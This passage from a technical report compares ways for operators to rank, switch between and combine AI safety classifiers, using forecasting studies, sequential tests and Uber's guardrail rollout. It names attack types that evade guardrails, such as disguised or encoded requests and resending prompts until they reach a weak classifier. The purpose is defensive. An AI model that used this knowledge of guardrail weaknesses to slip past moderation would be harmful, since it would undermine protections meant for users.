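| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential weighting | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using only the latest score reduced the error by about a third in the yearly test and a fifth in the monthly one. Exponential weighting, which an operator can do in a spreadsheet, came close to Chronos-2 in both.

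Thomas and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose models. They picked the model with the highest forecast from every possible shortlist of a given size and checked how it did in the next period. In the yearly test, the latest score and Chronos-2 both found the best model more often than the long average did, and their advantage grew with the length of the shortlist. Both methods also roughly halved the share of choices that fell more than two accuracy points below the best model. On the example service, a miss rate two points higher means 100 more missed harmful messages a day.

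In the monthly test, Chronos-2 again improved the choice of model. But choosing by the latest score found the best model less often than choosing by the long average, and more often led to a model that scored over two points below the best.

### Errors that all the models share

A forecast can be far off for every candidate and still put them in the right order. Suppose attacks are about to become harder, so that R will miss 20% of harmful messages next month and S will miss 25%. An operator has two forecasts:

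| Forecast | R | S | Average error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier months | 10% | 15% | 10 points | R |
| Latest month | 22% | 21% | 3 points | S |

The long average is ten points too low for both classifiers, so it still ranks them correctly. The latest month's scores are much closer for both, but they are two points too high for R and four too low for S, so the operator wrongly picks R.

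To separate these effects, Thomas and colleagues measured how much each method reduced the error compared with the long average, before and after removing the error common to all the models.

| Forecast | Cut in total error | Cut in model-specific error | Choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year | 35.1% | 25.5% | Better |
| Chronos-2, yearly | 37.1% | 23.0% | Better |
| Latest month | 19.8% | 3.3% | Worse |
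| Chronos-2, monthly | 38.2% | 23.3% | Better |

The latest month therefore mostly adds information about how difficult the period was, which affects all the models. For example, Thomas and colleagues report that two versions of GPT-5.6 both got worse over the years at predicting scientific citations and better at answering questions about news articles.

The choices got worse despite the 3.3% cut because that figure averages over all 19 models, while the choice depends on the few at the top, where a small error can reverse the order. Noise is probably the main source of such errors. A typical month held about 100 items in the smallest of the ten datasets and about 10,000 in the largest. Thomas and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the better monthly forecasts from methods that use several months at once. An operator with 100 harmful messages in a window has about as little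 data as the smallest dataset had in a month, and so has more reason than Thomas and colleagues did to distrust a single month.

The same caution applies to the paper's results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding new problems. Using the latest month's score cut the forecast error by 45%, but much of that gain could also come from changes shared across models, which wouldn't help in choosing between them. The paper reports no test of choosing between models on this benchmark.

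### When the order reverses

Long averages fail in a different way, by responding too slowly to changes in ranking. In the paper-sorting task described at the start of this report, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct kept the highest long average for years after Qwen3-32B began to outperform it, because most of the scores in the average came from before the change.

If one classifier leads by three points for 12 months and then trails by three, its long average stays higher for another 12 months. If it then trails by only one point, its long average stays higher for three years. Thomas and colleagues found reversals between reasoning and non-reasoning versions of one model, large and small models in one family, similarly capable models from different families, and commercial and open models.

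How fast a ranking goes out of date depends on the subject. In another experiment, the team repeatedly trained pairs of language models, one on all the web text up to a given date and one on only the last five years of it. They then used test results to choose the model that would better predict the following year's text. Using the latest year's test, they chose correctly in 97% of cases across general web pages, medical papers and scientific preprints. With tests five years old, the success rate fell to 51% on general web pages, which is about chance, but hardly changed on the medical papers and preprints.

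Moderation traffic probably resembles general web pages more than medical papers, but the experiment compared only two training methods, and neither produced a classifier.

### Rarely finding the best and losing little

In an earlier forecasting experiment, *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) used 3,111 time series, most of them daily business and economic data. For each series they used the first 70% to choose among 50 forecasting models and the last 30% to score the choice. They repeated this with ten ways of testing the candidates, including several kinds of walk-forward test.

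The methods picked the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. But the chosen model's error was typically only 0.28% to 0.58% larger than the best model's, depending on the method. If the best model missed 10% of harmful messages and the same percentages applied, the example service would let through one to three more harmful messages a day than the 500 it would let through with the best model.

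Choosing this poorly can add little error because many of the candidates were nearly tied. The 50 models included close variants, such as random forests with 250 trees and with 500. Suppose an operator can narrow the field to the ten best candidates, whose errors are spread evenly from zero to 0.3% above the best, but must then choose among them at random. The operator will pick the best one only 10% of the time, but the error of the chosen model will average just 0.15% above the best.

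Text classifiers can score just as close together. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested how well different designs maintain their performance over time. On preprints from later periods, eight of its classifiers scored between 94.6% and 95.2%, so an operator who picked any of them would have been at most 0.6 points below the best. ModernBERT declined least but did not have the best later score.

The low losses that Cerqueira and colleagues report are medians, and on some series every method lost a great deal. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the typical loss was between 1.19% and 2.25%, about four times as large as on the full collection. An operator who has few harmful messages should expect losses closer to those on the short series. Safety classifiers can also differ from one another far more than variants of one forecasting model do.

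The worst of the ten methods scored the candidates once, on a stretch at the end of the data. Its typical loss of 0.58% was about twice that of a walk-forward test that averaged several periods. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation did nearly as well as the best methods, at 0.32%, although an earlier study by members of the same team had found it the worst at estimating the size of a model's error. Shuffling probably understated the errors of all 50 models by similar amounts, since they all trained on the same series. An operator comparing an in-house classifier with a commercial one can't assume that their errors will be understated equally.

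### Winners and losers in economics and finance

In *Model combinations through revised base-rates*, Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis (2021) compared six forecasting models on 15,315 yearly time series. For each series, they recorded which model did best over one six-year period and which did best over the next. Their published counts imply that the same model did best both times in about 22% of the series. If the results in the two periods had been unrelated, this would still have happened in about 20%.

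Last period's winner was therefore barely more likely than chance to win again. One model was the best in 31% of the series, so someone who always used it would have been right more often than someone who followed the latest winner. But always using it led to an average error about 5% larger, because it was more often among both the best and the worst models, and its bad results outweighed its good ones. So the share of correct picks is a poor substitute for selection regret.

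For quarterly and monthly series, Petropoulos and colleagues chose among 15 candidate models by their latest results. The chosen model was the best in the next period about 9% of the time, averaged over the candidates, compared with 7% by chance.

Older studies disagree about how long good performance lasts. James Stock and Mark Watson reported in 2003 that, in seven rich countries, an indicator that predicted growth or inflation well in one period often failed to do so in the next. Marco Aiolfi and Allan Timmermann (2006) compared forecasting models on economic data from the G7 countries and found strong persistence among both the best and the worst models. Mark Carhart's 1997 study of US share funds sorted the funds each year by their previous year's return. Costs and common influences on share prices explained almost all of the persistence in returns, and most of the rest came from the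 worst funds continuing to do badly.

Aiolfi and Timmermann found that the worst performers tend to stay bad, and so did Carhart. Even without knowing whether the best performers stay good, an operator can drop classifiers that have done badly in several windows and treat the order of the rest as uncertain.

### Rankings of safety classifiers on six new threats

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* gives the F1 scores of eight fixed open guardrails on six threats, in the order that the developers of a commercial guardrail dealt with them between April and June 2026. The developers did not use these scores to study selection, but we can easily use them to work out which guardrail an operator would have chosen for each threat. In the table, one operator always adopts the guardrail that scored highest on the previous threat. Another adopts the guardrail with the best average so far.

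| New threat | Best guardrail | Its F1 | F1 of the previous winner | F1 of the leader on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | Qwen3Guard-8B | 93 | – | – |
| False claims about territory | Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 89 | 34 | 55 |
| Help with gambling | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Role-play | YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 87 | 86 | 86 |
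| Requests disguised as mathematics | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 78 | 49 | 78 |

Over the last five threats, choosing the guardrail that had won on the previous threat gave an F1 averaging 18 points below the best choice. Choosing the one with the best long-run average left a gap of 8 points, and choosing at random would have left a gap of 26. The largest gap came after the second threat, which Qwen3Guard-0.6B won with an F1 of only 27. Every guardrail had failed on that threat, so winning it was weak evidence that a guardrail would do well on the next one.

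The bottom of the ranking was steadier than the top. ShieldGemma-2B came last on all six threats, and ShieldGemma-9B came seventh on five of them.

Five choices make a very small sample, and the conditions were unusual. The developers picked threats that had got past their own guardrail. The traffic mixed Chinese and English, while ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard are built mainly for English. F1, as noted earlier, also varies with the mix in each test set. Since none of the eight guardrails changed and the dates only set the order, the results show how well a ranking on one kind of threat predicts the ranking on another.

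### Rankings on six years of Reddit posts

Rankings look far more stable in the yearly scores from Di Bonaventura and colleagues. They tested 20 models, including the commercial moderation tools Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. They did not compare the yearly rankings, but ranking the models each year by the average of their F1 scores on hateful and harmless posts gives correlations between 0.93 and 0.99 from one year to the next. Even the 2017 and 2022 rankings have a correlation of 0.89.

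Part of this stability comes from models that no operator would consider. FLAN-T5-small, for example, flagged none of the hateful posts in any year, so it stayed near the bottom. Among the eight models that did best in 2017, the correlations between successive years range from 0.62 to 0.98. Perspective rose from eighth of these in 2017 to second in 2021. FLAN-T5-large was eight points ahead of Perspective in 2017 and seven points behind it in 2021.

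An operator who picked each year's classifier by the previous year's scores would have made one mistake in five years, in 2018. FLAN-T5-xl led GPT-4o by half a point in 2017, then trailed it by more than nine points in 2018. GPT-4o led in every later year. The 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, which is far too few for a half-point lead to mean anything.

The undated benchmarks showed no sign of predicting the classifiers' order on Reddit, which could be due to time or to the source of the posts. The source was probably the main reason, since the order within the Reddit posts changed so little over six years. Old labels from an operator's own service may therefore be a better guide than new labels from somewhere else.

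The Reddit evidence also has limits. The team used older posts to score models trained on recent data, so no operator could have made these choices at the time. Between about 30% and 50% of each year's posts were hateful, far more than on a live service. The people who wrote the posts were not trying to get past any of these models.

### Rare harm and opponents who react

A stable ranking can look unstable when there are few harmful messages to test on. Suppose the candidates' true miss rates never change, with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and reviewers test each candidate on separate messages. The table shows the expected correlation between miss rates measured in two successive windows.

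| Harmful messages per window | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

If an operator sees only ten harmful messages a week, a different classifier can rank first each week by chance, so the operator learns almost nothing about whether the true order changes. This may be part of why the yearly results on language models look better than the monthly ones.

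A more serious difference from the forecasting studies is that a classifier's rank can fall because the operator chose it and attackers adapted. A forecasting model's success does not make the weather or the price of bread harder to predict. None of the studies above measured the effect of attackers adapting. The guardrails in the threat comparison were not protecting the service whose traffic supplied the tests, and nobody was attacking the language models on the benchmarks.

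New attacks can also make the candidates' errors less alike. *McNdroid* (2026) trained three Android malware classifiers on apps from 2013, each using a different kind of information about the app, and tested them on every year up to 2025. Their verdicts agreed well in 2014, with a kappa of 0.77, but by 2024 kappa was below zero. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) This doesn't show that the ranking changed, because kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy. But as verdicts diverge, the candidates have less error in common, so less of the change in their performance is the shared kind that leaves a ranking intact. If an operator's candidates disagree more each month, their ranking will probably become less reliable.

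### How to run the missing test

Researchers could measure the persistence of safety classifier rankings with data that already exist. The Civil Comments dataset, which Xin and colleagues split by date to study drift, contains dated comments from news sites with toxicity labels. The ten months of jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues assembled would provide a second, smaller test. One way to run it is as follows:

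1. Take at least eight fixed classifiers from different developers and score every item once, keeping the raw scores.
2. Divide the items into months. At the end of each month, set every threshold for a 1% false alarm rate using only the harmless items seen so far.
3. Choose a classifier by the latest month's miss rate, by the average of all earlier months and by exponential weighting.
4. Record the selection regret of each choice in the following month, along with the correlation between the two months' rankings.
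5. Run the split-half check described earlier on each month's harmful items, keeping all the variants of a jailbreak template in the same half.
6. Repeat the test with fewer harmful items, down to the ten or 100 that an operator might have.

The sixth step is the most useful in practice because it would show how many labels an operator needs before the latest month's results become a better guide than the long-term average.

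Public data would leave two problems unsolved. Most current safety classifiers are newer than both datasets and may have been trained on parts of them, which could favour some candidates over others. The people who wrote the comments and jailbreaks also could not have adapted to these classifiers, which did not exist yet. To measure the effect of such adaptation, a platform would have to publish its shadow scores from before and after a real switch.

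## When to switch classifiers and when to combine them

The simplest selection rule is to deploy whichever candidate did best on the latest test window. *PDx* (2025), a system for predicting loan defaults, follows this rule. Each month its operators compare the model in use with several challengers and deploy the winner.

When candidates are nearly equal, this rule chooses between them mostly by chance. Suppose candidates T and U each have a true miss rate of 10% for harmful messages, and reviewers find 100 harmful messages a week.

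| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by T | 9 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Missed by U | 11 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Deployed the next week | T | U | T | U | T | T | U | U |

The operator switches five times. From week 2 to week 8, the deployed classifiers miss 74 of the labelled messages, compared with 73 for T alone and 69 for U alone. With two equal candidates, the leader would change about 26 times a year. With eight, it would change in seven weeks out of eight. A seven-week rolling window would cut the changes between T and U to about nine a year.

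### A margin that covers the cost of switching

Each switch takes work. The operator has to set new thresholds, and reviewers have to get used to a different mix of false alarms. The new classifier may also fail on messages that the test data did not contain. An operator can allow for these costs by switching only when the lower confidence limit of the paired gap exceeds a margin $c$:

$$\hat\Delta-z\,\text{SE}>c,\qquad c=\frac{C}{H\,N}.$$

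Here $C$ is the number of missed harmful messages that the operator considers as bad as one switch, $H$ is the number of days the operator expects to keep the new classifier, and $N$ is the number of harmful messages a day. If a switch on the example service is as bad as 4,500 misses and the operator expects to keep the new classifier for 90 days, the margin is 4,500/(90 × 5,000), or one percentage point. If the operator expects to keep it for only 30 days, the margin is three points.

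*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of network attack detection, also defines a switch as worthwhile when its future gain over a set horizon exceeds the cost of deployment. It distinguishes the alarm that prompts retraining from the evidence that the retrained model is better. *The Challenger* (2025) also considers when to switch, since waiting lets the operator learn more about the challenger but leaves less time to benefit from it.

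Suppose the incumbent, S, misses 15% of harmful messages and the challenger, R, misses 10%. After one week with 100 harmful messages, R typically leads by five points, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of −0.4 points. After two weeks, the lower limit is typically 1.2 points, just above the margin. If the operator noticed R only because it was the best of seven challengers, the operator also needs to shrink the estimate of its lead.

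Dutta (2026), in *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, tested a minimum margin for replacing models that forecast cryptocurrency prices. Each challenger was a refitted copy of the incumbent and ran alongside it for a week. It replaced the incumbent only if its average loss was at least 0.0001 lower, and 114 of 528 challengers met that margin. Forecast loss was 0.08% lower than when every challenger was installed after the same week's wait, and 0.04% lower than when the whole model was never refitted.

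The size of the margin hardly affected the loss. Raising it from zero to 0.0005 reduced switches from 122 to 97. Dutta scored about 13 million forecasts, so even a one-week trial contained little sampling noise. An operator with 100 harmful messages a week has far more noise, which a larger margin might guard against. However, stricter acceptance rules brought no gain in Hu and Tang's experiments, where data were scarce, so the operator should check the margin in a walk-forward test.

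### Why weekly re-testing causes false switches

A 5% error rate applies to a single test. If the operator tests T against U on new labels every week for a year, the chance that at least one test wrongly favours T is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Testing each week on all the labels collected so far lowers this chance, but it is still well above 5%. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that 50 two-sided tests on a growing sample produce at least one false positive 32% of the time.

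Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, found the same problem in model leaderboards. They simulated six equally accurate models and recalculated the ranking intervals 200 times as results arrived. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the operator looks at it. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets on the challenger. The gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the current total on every harmful message:

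$$E_t=E_{t-1}\,(1+\lambda Z_t).$$

$Z_t$ is 1 if only the incumbent misses message $t$, −1 if only the challenger misses it, and 0 if they agree. If the challenger is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavourable. The total then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by a result Jean Ville published in 1939. The operator can check the total after every message and switch when it reaches 20.

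When R is compared with S at $\lambda=0.5$, each message that only S misses multiplies the total by 1.5, and each that only R misses halves it. A typical week has eight messages that only S misses and three that only R misses, so the total is 3.2 after one week, 10.3 after two and 32.9 after three. The operator would switch in the third week, after roughly 260 harmful messages. A single one-sided test at the 5% level would typically need just under 120, so being able to check the total at any time roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

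The operator subtracts 0.01 from every $Z_t$ to require a lead of more than one percentage point. The total then shrinks slightly whenever the candidates agree, and a typical run passes 20 in the fifth week. The margins that such a test has not yet ruled out form a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval that holds simultaneously at all times.

Testing seven challengers at once makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the target by seven, to 140, which R would typically reach in the fifth week without a margin. Khosravi and Huo use a more efficient correction that ranks every candidate. They list all possible orderings, including ties, and discard those that the bets contradict. The exact version is practical for up to about eight candidates, which have 545,835 possible orderings.

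Anytime-valid tests leave more comparisons undecided than fixed-sample tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. An anytime-valid test could not separate five of the pairs, compared with four for a fixed-sample test.

These guarantees also depend on how the messages arise. Khosravi and Huo assume that messages come from a fixed benchmark in random order or are drawn independently from an unchanging source. Copied attacks violate this assumption, and eight copies of one attack that only S misses would multiply the gambler's total by almost 26. The operator should therefore place one bet per campaign, using the average of $Z_t$ over its messages.

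Changing traffic requires a different method. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) let the gap between two forecasters change over time and test whether one has been better on average so far. This avoids assumptions about how the outcomes arise, but a challenger that has only recently become better can still have a worse average. Restarting the test discards the outdated history, but each restart adds another chance of a false switch. Four tests a year, each with a 5% chance of error, could produce a false switch in up to 20% of years.

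*Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (Frazier and Poskitt, 2025) presents another method that uses bets. It is designed to choose between two forecasting methods, whereas most older tests check whether a new method beats an established one. Frazier and Poskitt prove that their procedure eventually reaches a decision. In their simulations, it detected real differences more often than common tests did in cases where those tests can be expected to fail. None of this work tested safety classifiers.

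### Acting on a limit for the current error rate

A paired test can take weeks, and the current classifier may become unsafe before it ends. Lamaakal and colleagues built a controller, Drift2Act, that chooses what to do in the meantime. It gets labels for a random sample from the recent window and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound stays below a chosen level, the controller makes only minor adjustments, such as recalibrating scores. When the bound rises above that level, the controller hands cases to people or another fallback, then schedules a return to an earlier model or a full retraining. Waiting periods keep it from repeating these larger steps too soon.

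The tests of the controller used three streams of images, with a maximum error rate of 20% and delayed labels. The table shows the results for images of tissue samples from several hospitals. Costs are in arbitrary units, with 1.5 for returning to an earlier model and 12 for retraining.

| Policy | Safety violations | Recovery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms without action | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
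| Constant adaptation | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Scheduled retraining | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Controller without the error limit | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Full controller | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

Checking the error limit therefore prevented the last seven violations but raised the cost by about a third. Where harm is rare, as on the example service, the limit would have to apply to the miss rate instead of the overall error rate, so the operator would need labels on harmful messages. Also, returning to an earlier classifier helps only if that classifier handles the new attack.

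*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses bets to monitor several thresholds at once. If $z_t$ is the loss on item $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable average loss, each item multiplies the gambler's total by $1+\lambda(z_t-\epsilon)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. An alarm goes off when the total reaches $1/\delta$. For any threshold that stays within the limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, whatever kind of shift occurs.

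That guarantee applies to each threshold separately. Timans and colleagues point out that it does not hold when an operator repeatedly chooses among the thresholds that have raised no alarm. Choosing a replacement after an alarm still requires a paired comparison.

### Gradual switching with fixed share

If the candidates already run side by side, switching between them may add almost no overhead. The operator can then divide the traffic among them and adjust the shares each week. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced an algorithm for this, called fixed share, in 1995. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) credits them with the first published treatment of the case where the best predictor changes over time.

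Each candidate $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the weights sum to 1. After seeing each candidate's loss $\ell_i$, the operator updates the weights in two steps:

$$v_i=\frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta\ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\ell_j}},\qquad w_i^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,v_i+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The first step cuts weights exponentially according to loss, at a rate set by $\eta$. The second step takes a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight and spreads it evenly over the $K$ candidates. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes a slight variant in which each candidate's share goes only to the other candidates.

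Suppose that A has done well for months and holds 65% of the weight, while the other seven candidates hold 5% each. Attackers now move to encoded text, so A misses 22% of the week's harmful messages, B misses 14% and the others miss 20%. With $\eta=10$ and $\alpha=0.04$, the update is:

| | Old weight | Miss rate | After the loss step | After sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.0% | 22% | 57.6% | 55.8% |
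| B | 5.0% | 14% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Each of the other six | 5.0% | 20% | 5.4% | 5.7% |

The sharing step matters most for a candidate that has done badly for a long time. Without it, B's weight could fall to a millionth of A's. If B then missed eight points fewer than A every week, it would need about 17 weeks to catch up. Sharing keeps every weight at or above 0.5%, so B would need at most about seven weeks. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) derives a suitable share that is proportional to the expected number of changes divided by the number of rounds. Two changes a year with weekly updates give about 0.04.

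The guarantee compares fixed share with the best sequence of candidates that anyone could have picked in hindsight, with at most $m$ changes in $T$ rounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove that for losses between 0 and 1 and the best settings of $\eta$ and $\alpha$, the total excess loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac T2\left((m+1)\ln K+T\,h\!\left(\frac{m+1}{T}\right)\right)},\qquad h(x)=-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x).$$

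This holds for any sequence of losses, even if they drift or depend on each other. If changes are rare, the average excess per round falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. But over a year of weekly updates, with eight candidates and two changes, the formula only limits the average excess to 41 percentage points a week, or about 12 if all the miss rates stay within a 30-point range. An operator therefore has to use a walk-forward test to find out how well fixed share works in practice.

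The guarantee also applies to measured losses, which are very noisy when they are based on 100 harmful messages. When $\eta$ is 10, a random error of three percentage points changes a weight by about 35%. A smaller $\eta$ reduces this effect but slows the response to real changes.

Sending each message to a randomly drawn candidate would match the algorithm's weighted average loss but let an attacker resend a prompt until it reached a weak classifier. Assigning each user to one candidate for the week makes this harder.

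### When the operator can score only the classifier in use

Fixed share needs every candidate's loss in every round, which learning researchers call full feedback. Shadow mode provides it for a filter that reads prompts, because all eight candidates can score the same prompts and reviewers can label a sample that doesn't depend on which candidate was in use.

Sometimes the operator gets feedback only on the deployed classifier. Privacy rules may forbid sending messages to several vendors, or the budget may cover only one. If a classifier interrupts conversations, the operator also cannot observe how they would have continued under a different classifier. Choosing a classifier is then a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who learns about slot machines only by playing them. The operator has to balance using the classifier that seems best against trying the others.

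Sliding-window UCB, short for upper confidence bound, does this with recent results only. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses its performance under abrupt changes. For miss rates, it deploys the candidate with the lowest value of

$$\hat m_i(\tau)-\sqrt{\frac{\xi\ln\min(t,\tau)}{N_i(\tau)}},$$

where $\hat m_i(\tau)$ is its measured miss rate over the last $\tau$ rounds, $N_i(\tau)$ is the number of those rounds in which it was in use, and $\xi$ sets how much to explore. A candidate that the operator hasn't used lately gets a large deduction and therefore another trial.

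The paper proves that the method is close to the best possible when changes are abrupt, and that a policy that settles very quickly on the best option under stable conditions must respond slowly when conditions change. In simulations, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) found that the method works well when its window roughly matches the time between changes. That time is usually unknown, and *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no window length achieves the best possible long-run rate, even with at most one change.

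Exploration on live traffic also exposes users to weak classifiers. If the best candidate misses 10% of harmful messages and another misses 20%, using the weaker one for a week lets through an extra 3,500 harmful messages on the example service. Operators should prefer shadow mode when they can use it. When they can't, giving a challenger a small random share of users puts fewer people at risk than giving it all the traffic for a week.

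### Combining two classifiers

The operator may be able to use both classifiers instead of choosing one. R misses 10% of harmful messages and S misses 15%, but only 7% get past both. Flagging every message that either classifier flags would therefore catch 150 more harmful messages a day than using R alone. If the two classifiers never raise a false alarm on the same message, the false alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%. This adds 9,950 false alarms a day, or about 66 for each extra harmful message caught.

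R could also catch more harmful messages by itself with a lower threshold, so the fair comparison is at equal false alarm rates. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves with equal spread for harmful and harmless messages, and that R's and S's scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, which reproduces the 7% overlap in their misses.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
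| R alone | 1% | 10% |
| Average of the two scores | 1% | 9% |
| Either classifier flags | 1.6% | 7% |
| R alone with a lower threshold | 1.6% | 7% |
| Average of the two scores | 1.6% | 6% |

Under these assumptions, the any-flag rule does no better than a lower threshold on R. Averaging helps a little, because a message with moderately high scores from both classifiers can exceed the combined threshold. If R and S made their errors independently, combining them would help much more. The any-flag rule would miss 1.5% at a false alarm rate of 2%, while R alone would miss 6%. An operator should look for a second classifier that makes different mistakes from the first, even if it scores slightly worse on its own.

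With all eight candidates, the any-flag rule catches most harmful messages but gives reviewers too many false alarms. In the example week used earlier for sampling, it would have caught 34,000 of the 35,000 harmful messages, a miss rate of 2.9%. It would also have flagged 266,000 harmless messages, a false alarm rate of 3.8%.

Pal and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added a list of forbidden requests to a guardrail that already had a list of allowed ones. The share of bad messages it approved fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate messages it blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. This is only an analogy, since one classifier applied both lists. The any-flag rule makes more sense where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, combines several models to judge chatbot answers. Its developers chose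 a combination rule that prioritizes missing few violations and producing repeatable results. They keep the exact rule secret so that nobody can tune a chatbot to it.

Averaging works only if the scores are on the same scale. A score of 0.6 from one vendor may mean the same as 0.9 from another, so the operator should calibrate each classifier first and set a new threshold for the average.

### Equal weights or weights from the recent record

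An operator could give more weight to candidates with better recent results, for example with the fixed-share weights. Economic forecasters have tried many such schemes, and a plain average is hard to beat. James Stock and Mark Watson reported in 2004 that, for forecasts of output growth in seven countries, the combinations that reacted least to recent performance, such as the mean, were the most successful. They called this the forecast combination puzzle. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis argued in 2009 that errors in estimating the weights explain much of it. When the best weights are nearly equal, the noise from estimating them on a short record outweighs the reduction in bias.

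Combinations also did well against single models in the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, making up 12 of the 17 most accurate methods. But the runner-up used weights that a machine learning model learned from a very large collection of series. Petropoulos and colleagues also learn weights from other series. They record how often each model turned out best after a given model had looked best, and use those frequencies as weights. They report that this beat standard statistical benchmarks across tens of thousands of series. An operator has only one service to learn from, so these successes are hard to copy.

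A plain average does badly when some classifiers are much worse than the rest, or when several are close copies, which together get too much weight. A sensible default is to remove the classifiers that have repeatedly done badly, keep one from each family, and average those with equal weights. This advice comes from forecasting, which doesn't involve false alarms or adaptive attackers.

Running several classifiers on every message also takes more computing power and can delay replies. Response time affected Pal and colleagues' choice of a single model. The model they deployed approved 15% of a set of general attacks, while another candidate approved 7%. But that candidate took 150 milliseconds on a typical request, compared with 95 for the deployed model, and wrongly blocked slightly more legitimate requests.

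### Old and severe cases that every candidate must pass

Recent labels don't show how well a classifier catches attacks that have temporarily stopped. With a seven-week window, an attack that disappeared eight weeks ago doesn't affect the choice, so an operator could adopt a classifier that no longer catches it. When the attack returns, the classifier will start missing it before the window includes any of those misses. Very severe attacks may be too rare to appear in a typical window.

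A fixed test set protects against this. The operator collects old attacks and severe cases with clear labels, and rejects any candidate that misses too many of them, however good its recent score. Pal and colleagues use such a "golden" set as a minimum standard for Uber's guardrail. Every update must pass tests on this set and two others, one of difficult attacks and one sampled from live traffic.

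The pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose the set has 300 cases of one kind and a candidate may miss at most five. A candidate with a true miss rate of 1% passes about 92% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% passes about 12% of the time. If the operator applied the same mark separately to 20 kinds of attack, the candidate with the 1% miss rate would pass all 20 only 17% of the time. To avoid rejecting nearly every candidate, the operator can set looser limits for most kinds and keep strict ones for the most severe.

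The operator should use the test set only to decide which classifiers to consider. Ranking them by their test scores would favor those that are best at catching old attacks. The test set also loses its value if developers train on it, so the operator should keep it private and add new variants of the old attacks. After a policy change, reviewers have to check its labels again.

### How Uber replaces a guardrail

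Of the published work discussed here, Pal and colleagues give the most detailed account of replacing a safety classifier's rules in live use. Uber's team usually changes the written lists of allowed and forbidden requests that the model applies, rather than the model itself. They edit a copy of the lists, so the active version stays unchanged.

The new version must first meet preset limits on security, usefulness, reliability and response time. An independent reviewer must approve every activation. The version then runs in shadow mode on a sample of traffic while the team examines where it disagrees with the active version. Next, it makes real decisions in a limited rollout. If its performance drops, the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous version. The team keeps the examples that prompted a change separate from those used to approve it, and puts all variants of an attack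 campaign in the same group.

Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much each stage contributed. The account describes the order of the stages but gives no statistical rule for how large an improvement must be.

Large deployments may also combine detectors. Pal and colleagues note that Meta runs LlamaFirewall in production. This system chains separate scanners for jailbreaks, agent reasoning and code.

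### A procedure for the example service

The following procedure combines these methods for the service with eight candidates and 2,000 labels a week. Its numbers are starting points that the operator should check in a walk-forward test.

1. Run all eight candidates in shadow mode on the same prompts and store their scores. Set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on recent harmless messages. Enter an equal average of the better, dissimilar candidates as a ninth candidate, with its own threshold.
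2. Remove any candidate that fails the fixed test of old and severe cases.
3. Each week, draw the 2,000 labels from groups based on all the candidates' scores, and have people label them. Mark which harmful messages belong to the same campaign.
4. Compare each challenger with the incumbent over about seven weeks of labels, restarting after any known break. Shrink the leads, and nominate the challenger with the largest one if it exceeds the one-point margin.
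5. Test the nominee on new labels only, with the betting method and the one-point margin. Place one bet per campaign. The messages on which two candidates disagree all belong to the group that at least one candidate flagged, where every label has the same weight, so the bets need no correction for sampling.
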